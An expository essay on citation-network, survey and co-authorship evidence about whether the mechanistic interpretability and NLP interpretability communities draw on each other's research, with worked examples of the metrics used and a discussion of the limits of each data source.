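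Suppose two translation papers are linked to each other, two dialogue papers are linked to each other, and a fifth paper is linked to all four. The fifth paper is the only connection between the two groups, so removing it would split the network in two. The other four papers form six pairs, and the fifth paper lies on the shortest path for four of those pairs, or two-thirds.

The values are very small in a large network. The median for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, so a typical one lies on about one in eight million shortest paths. This put interpretability second among the tracks, behind large language models at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

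Leydesdorff (2009), in *"Betweenness Centrality" as an Indicator of the "Interdisciplinarity" of Scientific Journals*, gives two reasons to be cautious about betweenness centrality. First, a large journal can score highly just because it has many links. Across 7,379 journals, Leydesdorff found a correlation of 0.509 between betweenness and the number of journals citing each one. Mosbach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.328 in a similar check on papers, so their measure is less of a stand-in for popularity. Second, the values depend on where the researcher draws the boundary of the network. Mosbach and colleagues calculated their rankings from ACL and EMNLP papers alone, and interpretability might move up or down if the network included NeurIPS, BlackboxNLP and Anthropic's website.

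### Influence on other work

A citation may reflect very little influence, so two of the authors also read the titles and abstracts of the 556 papers. Of these, 456 were on other subjects, and Semantic Scholar had marked one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers as highly influential on each. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. Interpretability research therefore helps people build things, but the study's examples draw little on research into the inside of a model. Some methods for reducing bias cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. Other methods build on an experiment about which features of the examples in a prompt matter.

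Of the 50 most-cited NLP papers outside interpretability, 28 had no interpretability work among their major influences, although papers in this group often cite such work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential NLP research acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. Some of these papers had little chance to draw on such findings. HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset on the list, came out in 2018, two years before interpretability had its own track.

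The researchers also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, recruiting them through their own contacts, social media and NLP mailing lists. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, and there were 27 industry researchers and 17 professors. Most respondents (61%) did not work on interpretability, but 60% of that group said it gave them research ideas. Respondents tended to think that without interpretability, NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years, but more slowly. They rated interpretability most important for work on bias and reasoning, and 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models.

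133 of the 138 survey respondents considered interpretability research important. People who already cared about the subject were probably more willing to fill in a 12-minute survey about it, so this figure is likely too high for NLP as a whole. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for NLP's progress than the others did.

### Why this is a different question

The study provides fairly good evidence on whether interpretability matters to the rest of NLP. It cannot be used to determine whether the MI community and NLPI researchers cite each other, which was the subject of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected, because it puts both communities in the same category. If an Anthropic researcher cites a probing paper from ACL, this counts as one interpretability paper citing another. If MI researchers started citing ACL work much more often, interpretability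 would look more inward-looking by this measure, even as the two communities grew closer.

The choice of starting papers is another problem. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge leaving out BlackboxNLP, several other ACL venues, the main machine-learning conferences, the alignment forums and Anthropic's site. Papers from these sources enter the graph only if they cite, or are cited by, an ACL or EMNLP paper.

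Limiting the starting set to ACL and EMNLP papers from 2018 to 2023 can exclude many relevant citations. For example, in 2023 Anthropic's researchers cited six groups' papers that had applied sparse coding to language, but the graph could contain at most one of those citations. Only the paper by Panigrahi and colleagues appeared at either conference in that period. The other five came out too early, in a journal, at a different conference, at a workshop or as a preprint. Geiger's 2020 paper on interchange interventions is also missing from the starting set, because it appeared at BlackboxNLP.

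The graph also can't be used to calculate what share of MI papers' references go to ACL and EMNLP, because it leaves out most of their other references. Nor does it cover enough time to show whether citation habits changed after the public complaints began in 2023. The starting papers end that year, and although some of the citing papers are from 2024, that leaves very little time for habits to change.

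### MI ideas among NLP researchers

The survey offers some evidence that MI has also influenced NLP. One question was how often people used concepts from interpretability research in their daily work. Along with probing, its examples included the "residual stream" and "induction heads", both associated with Anthropic's work. The authors evidently expected NLP researchers to recognise these terms. Among respondents who worked on other subjects, the median answer was "sometimes", but the answers do not show which concepts they used.

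Respondents could also list up to five papers that had influenced them, and 29 papers came up more than once. About five of these concerned mechanistic interpretability, and seven involved probing. The influential works that Mosbach and colleagues discuss include Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformer circuits, which they credit with the image of a model reading from and writing to a residual stream, and Kevin Wang's study of how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.

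Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is not among the leading themes of the 50 most-cited interpretability papers from ACL and EMNLP. The contrast with the survey probably reflects where MI researchers publish more than how much NLP researchers value their work. Anthropic's framework appeared on the company's site, so it could not have been on the conference list, however many NLP researchers had read it.

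But five papers is a small number, and some respondents were already close to the MI community. Those who agreed to be named include David Bau, Aaron Mueller, Christopher Potts and Alessandro Stolfo. NLP researchers' interest in MI also doesn't show that MI researchers were reading ACL papers.

### Extending the data

Mosbach and colleagues released their code and data. In October 2024, someone on a mailing list for language researchers asked for a citation graph of the ACL Anthology, and Gautam (2024) replied with a link to theirs and invited people to use it.

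To calculate citation shares between the two communities, a researcher would first need to add papers from BlackboxNLP, the MI workshops, the forums and Anthropic's site, with their complete reference lists. The researcher could then use Semantic Scholar's labels to roughly estimate how many citations are only background and how many involve using a method or comparing results.

Identifying the communities would be harder. The existing classifier sorts papers by subject, while Saphra and Wiegreffe sort them by how the lead authors entered the field. The graph stores each paper's title, abstract and venue, but someone would have to look up the authors and judge their backgrounds. A classifier trained on titles and abstracts might mostly learn each group's vocabulary, and it would misclassify papers by NLP researchers who adopted the word "mechanistic".

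Other studies suggest ways to do parts of this work. Calderon and Reichart searched by topic instead of venue for *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024). They retrieved 14,676 papers from Semantic Scholar and used a language model to narrow them down to 2,009 relevant ones. In a check of 100 papers, 96% of those the model had labeled relevant were relevant. This approach can find NLP interpretability papers from any conference, but the results depend on the search terms. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability", they got 24 papers, although the first MI workshop alone had accepted 93.

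*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) is closer to the count needed, though it covers two other neighbouring subjects, reward models and evaluation metrics. It analyses the citations of more than 50,000 papers, assigns venues to fields, and compares the age of the references. The 2025 papers on reward models cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, against 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics. A similar comparison could show whether MI papers overlook older research in general or only research from NLP.

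The study's method of assigning fields would need changes to work here. It treats *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as a machine-learning venue, so both *Open Problems* and the review by Bereska and Gavves would count as machine learning rather than MI. It leaves out AAAI because that conference covers all of AI, so it would exclude Subramanian's 2018 paper on sparse autoencoders.

Nobody appears to have extended the graph to compare MI with NLPI. Later papers have mostly cited its findings. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the study as evidence that interpretability has mainly influenced how people think, since most citations do not credit interpretability work with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This is a gloomier reading than the original paper's, which emphasised the new methods that interpretability had inspired.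 Mosbach, Geva, Saphra and Wiegreffe are among the 2026 paper's co-authors.

Adding recent ACL papers would at least bring in more mechanistic interpretability work. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, found 108 papers on interpretability or explainability among 1,978 accepted at ACL. Mechanistic work made up a larger fraction at ACL than at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference.

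The closest thing to the missing coverage is a database of about 13,000 studies that Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built in *Mechanist* for an AI system that proposes and tests hypotheses about how models work. They took papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and added blog posts that academic databases do not index, mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire. The database records which works each paper cites, so it could provide many of the references that the ACL graph lacks. But it classifies studies by the part of the model, the application and the method, not by community. Anyone using it to compare MI with NLPI would still have to add the authors' backgrounds, collect the missing forum posts and probably extract the references from many of the blog posts by hand.

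## Citation and publication counts from 2025 and 2026

No study published by early December 2026 appears to count citations between the MI community and NLPI directly. The closest studies count things such as citations between whole fields, papers that use a particular phrase, or co-authors. They are useful because a direct count would need many of the same steps and run into the same problems.

### Citations between fields

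Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, collected 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in NLP, machine learning and computer vision. To see how much each field draws on the others, they calculated a ratio called propensity:

propensity = observed citations from field A to field B / citations expected if authors ignored field boundaries

Suppose vision papers make 100 citations, and a fifth of the papers they could cite are about NLP. If authors chose citations without regard to field, about 20 would go to NLP papers. If 10 actually do, the propensity is 10 / 20 = 0.5. A value above 1 means that authors cite a field more than expected from its size.

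Muntakim and colleagues report that from 2022 to 2024 each field cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as much as expected. These figures come from their main graph, which links papers mostly by content, and not from reference lists. Some links join papers with very similar abstracts. Others connect a sentence in one paper, such as an admission of a limitation, to papers on related subjects. Two papers can therefore be linked even if neither cites the other.

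As a check, they repeated the calculation with real references from Semantic Scholar, which were available for 21,633 of the papers. Papers cited their own field 1.99 to 2.26 times as much as expected. The table gives the results for 2022 to 2024. Its percentages are approximate shares of each field's citations within the collection, calculated by multiplying each propensity by the size of the cited field.

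| Citing field | To NLP | To machine learning | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 1.99 (82%) | about 0.56 (16%) | 0.06 (2%) |
| Machine learning | 0.38 (16%) | 2.26 (65%) | 0.65 (19%) |
| Vision | 0.11 (5%) | 1.12 (32%) | 2.12 (64%) |

NLP has the highest share of citations to its own field but the lowest propensity to cite itself, because a larger field has a lower maximum propensity. NLP papers make up 41% of the collection, so even if they cited only each other, NLP's propensity would be 1 / 0.41, or about 2.4. Machine learning makes up 29%, so its maximum is about 3.5.

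The same limit would cause problems in a study of MI and NLPI because the MI community has grown so quickly. If MI went from 10% to 40% of interpretability papers, the ceiling on its propensity to cite itself would fall from 10 to 2.5. That propensity could drop a long way even if MI researchers read no more widely than before.

Muntakim and colleagues also divided the decade into three periods, 2015–2018, 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. They say the pattern was consistent across all three but give figures only for the last, so readers cannot tell whether the fields were becoming more or less connected. Even figures for all three periods would have ended in 2024, only a year after the complaints about MI began.

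### Why fields are the wrong unit

A gap between machine learning and NLP doesn't show whether there is a gap within interpretability, partly because interpretability is a small part of each field. Suppose machine-learning papers make 10,000 citations, 200 of them in MI papers. If MI authors tripled their citations to NLP from 20 to 60 and cited less of something else, the share of machine learning's citations going to NLP would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. That change would address most of the complaints but be too small to notice in a table like the one above.

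The opposite mistake is also possible, because both communities publish at the same conferences. An MI researcher might publish at EMNLP and cite a dozen recent ACL papers on language models but none on probing. Those citations would count as NLP citing NLP, which would make NLP look more inward-looking and provide no evidence about MI. The collection's only machine learning venue is NeurIPS, so it also leaves out ICML, ICLR, the alignment forums and Anthropic's website.

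Fields also have legitimate reasons not to cite each other. Someone writing about detecting pedestrians in photographs rarely needs to cite a paper on translation. MI and NLPI researchers study the same models with overlapping methods, so it would be harder to justify if they cited each other as rarely.

The two graphs could be more useful together than separately, because a pair of papers with closely related content but no citation between them may be the kind of omission Casper complained about. Someone would still have to read the pairs. When three annotators checked 300 of the content links, the majority accepted the label on about 80% of them. The label for disputes was accepted least often, at 63%, because authors often write "unlike previous work" to describe a different method rather than a disagreement.

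### Finding the papers

Counting citations between MI and NLPI requires finding the papers first. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ran into two problems when they searched by keyword for their 2025 survey. One, which they call "broadness", is that researchers in medicine and biology also speak of mechanistic explanations, so the searches returned papers such as one that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours. Adding "machine learning" to the search helped in some databases, but in PubMed they would have had to sort the results by hand.

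They call the other problem "exclusion", meaning that a search misses relevant papers that don't use the term. In Web of Science, "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. These add up to 35, although the survey elsewhere gives a total of 24 for the same phrase. The same database listed 1,963 publications from 2024 under "explainable artificial intelligence".

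The search misses a larger share of NLPI work than of MI work, because much NLP research is older than the term and many NLP researchers have never adopted it. A citation study based on this search would include a good part of the MI community but very little of the NLPI community.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, avoided overly broad results by searching only five large AI conferences: ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They labelled 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 by topic, using author-supplied keywords where available and extracting others automatically. The label "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 papers came from three of the five conferences. The conferences also grew, but the label's share of all papers still rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

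These counts show how quickly MI researchers are gaining work from their own field to cite, but they don't measure whom the 100 papers cite.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would grow rapidly. They expect MI to reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, though in a test on earlier data only 27% of the topics they flagged went on to triple. A topic must also be new to meet their criteria, and MI is counted as new because its label became common only recently. Their method missed "interpretability", which grew 4.4-fold in the same test, because the term was too old. Counting labels will therefore make MI look new even where the research continues older work, an impression NLP researchers had objected to.

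The counting method may also undercount MI at ACL. Khanbayov and Kurban note that ACL authors tend to label papers by task, while ICML authors prefer to label them by research method. A circuit study of how a model handles grammar might therefore count under grammar at ACL but under MI at ICML.

### Papers coded by a language model

*Position*, a July 2026 position paper, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to read 617 papers on explainability and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The papers came from six editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. On average, 19% of the explainability papers at each conference were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. The share ranged from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025.

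Both methods are reasonable, but this one finds about twice as many MI papers as the keywords did. The percentages imply about 84 MI papers in 2023 and 2024, even without ICLR 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban found 40 in the same two years, although they also covered ACL, CVPR and an extra edition of ICLR. Gemini may have applied the term broadly, and the keyword method probably missed papers that describe circuits or autoencoders without using the label.

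Gemini also classified papers by whether they claimed to compare their approach with existing interpretability methods or to introduce something completely distinct from them. This question comes closer to distinguishing papers that use earlier work from those that only name it. On average, 74% of papers fell into the first group. A separate check of ACL 2025 papers gave 64%. Fewer of the ACL papers proposed a new method (66%, against 77%), and a paper without one has less to compare, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that NLP researchers are less careful.

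The published results don't combine the two questions, so they give no separate figure for MI papers. The 74% therefore doesn't show that comparison with existing methods is normal in MI. The results also don't record which methods the papers used for comparison. A paper that tested a new sparse autoencoder only against another sparse autoencoder would count, although NLP researchers had complained specifically about missing comparisons with older techniques such as probes. It would have been more useful to ask Gemini whether the paper reports a score for a method from before 2021, and which one.

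The accuracy of the coding is also uncertain. The authors compared Gemini's answers with their own on 25 randomly chosen paper-question pairs, and the answers matched on 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample averages about one check for each of the 20 questions, and it may not have included either of the two questions that matter here. The authors also note that Gemini recorded only what papers claim to do.

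### Co-authorship instead of citation

Citations may be the wrong thing to count. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to study a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They argue that a joint paper is direct evidence that people have engaged with each other's research, while a citation is a noisy signal of what its author took from the work. Citations also run in one direction, which makes it harder to measure the distance between two groups.

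Joint authorship is a strong argument in the dispute over mechanistic interpretability (MI), since co-authors normally have to agree on a question, a method and an interpretation of the results. The work by Marks, Belinkov and others on circuits built from autoencoder features is better evidence of contact between MI and NLP model analysis than a dozen passing references.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then labelled each author by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

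The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group because each mixed collaboration counts against both groups but only once in the total. In a hypothetical set of 100 collaborations, 47 are between safety researchers, 36 are between ethics researchers and 17 are between the two groups. Overall, 83 of the 100 stay within a group. Safety researchers take part in 64 collaborations, and 47 of those, or 73%, stay within their group.

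The figures may overstate the divide, because the labels come from the same papers as the collaborations. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always have the same label, whatever their reason for collaborating. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and found that their result was very unlikely to be due to chance, but this test doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between co-authors' labels and their shared papers. A study of MI and NLPI could avoid the problem by basing the labels on something outside the network, such as where people published before their first joint paper.

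They also measured how much the connection between the two groups depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which prolific authors connect many different people. The contact between MI and NLPI seems to depend heavily on Nanda, Belinkov and Geiger, but showing that this is unusual would require the same test.

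The distance between safety and ethics researchers showed more clearly in how many pairs were linked by a short chain of co-authors. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, moderately below the 21.5% connected when the labels were assigned at random.

### Reading without collaborating

The main objection to using co-authorship as a measure of separation is that people can learn from each other's papers without writing one together. Roytburg and Miller accept this, and say that their results measure social and institutional separation, while citation networks capture passive influence that theirs do not. A co-authorship network would have missed Anthropic's citations in 2023 to six groups that had applied sparse coding to language. It would also miss a researcher who reads Hewitt and Liang on control tasks, adds one to an experiment and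 credits them, even though the original complaint would not apply to that researcher.

Co-authorship also can't show which group is ignoring the other, so it can't test the charge that MI researchers ignore NLP work. A joint paper links both groups equally, whichever one reads the other's work.

People can also co-author a paper without discussing each other's research. *Open Problems* has 29 authors from both communities, or 406 pairs of co-authors, many of whom may never have done so. Roytburg and Miller's data would not have included that paper because it appeared in a journal, but large author lists are common at conferences too.

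Co-authorship seems to be a better measure than citations of whether two groups work together. Finding out whether one group credits the other requires reading its references, preferably while noting the purpose of each one.

### Missing references

A direct count would need reasonably complete reference lists, which the databases often don't have. Semantic Scholar had no reference data for about a third of the papers that Muntakim and colleagues collected, all of them from well-known conferences. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of systems that find patterns in tables, extracted the references from the PDFs of 180 works and found 959 citations among the works it surveyed. Semantic Scholar returned 809 such citations, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, returned only 109.

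That survey is also a good model for the missing study of MI and NLPI. It tested the suspicion that researchers on the same problem overlooked each other because they used different names for it. The survey gave each work the label that the work itself used, then checked whether works tended to cite others with the same label. A similar study could start with about 200 papers, few enough for people to check the labels and read the citations in context.

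Blog posts are harder to include because many have no PDF or formal reference list, and some credit earlier work only through a link or in the comments. But a study of conference papers alone would include very little MI work from before the complaints to compare with later work.

### Labels and people who belong to both groups

Disputed labels can change the result even when the references are complete. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), a study of computer simulations in biology, found that 69% to 83% of citations from papers in ecology, epidemiology and cancer research went to the same subfield. According to the study, misclassifying a paper turns its citations within a subfield into citations across subfields, which makes the subfields look closer than they are.

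The effect could be large for MI. Suppose 100 MI papers each cite 20 works from their own community and 5 from NLPI, so 20% of their citations go to NLPI. Now suppose the study also counts as MI 10 probing papers that NLP researchers have called "mechanistic", each citing 20 works from NLPI and 5 from MI. The share of the MI group's citations that go to NLPI rises to about 25%, although nobody has changed what they read.

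The cited papers need labels too. Barez and colleagues treat Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how a small recurrent network processes sentences as part of MI's history. An NLP researcher could claim the same paper as an ancestor of NLPI, and a cognitive scientist could object to both claims. If a study labeled all such early work as MI, an MI researcher who cited it would appear to be citing only their own community.

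People who belong to both groups are the hardest to handle, partly because they produce so much of the contact between them. Roytburg and Miller faced this problem with safety and ethics, where 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both subjects. Dropping Geiger, Geva or Belinkov from a study of MI and NLPI would remove some of the best evidence that the communities had grown closer. Assigning them to one side would be arbitrary, and would count some of their citations to their own earlier work as exchanges between the communities.

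One solution is to exclude self-citations and calculate the result three times, counting these researchers as MI, as NLPI and as a separate group. If the share of citations from MI to NLPI rose after 2023 in all three versions, their classification would matter little. If it rose only when they counted as MI, the increase would come from a few researchers who already knew the older literature.
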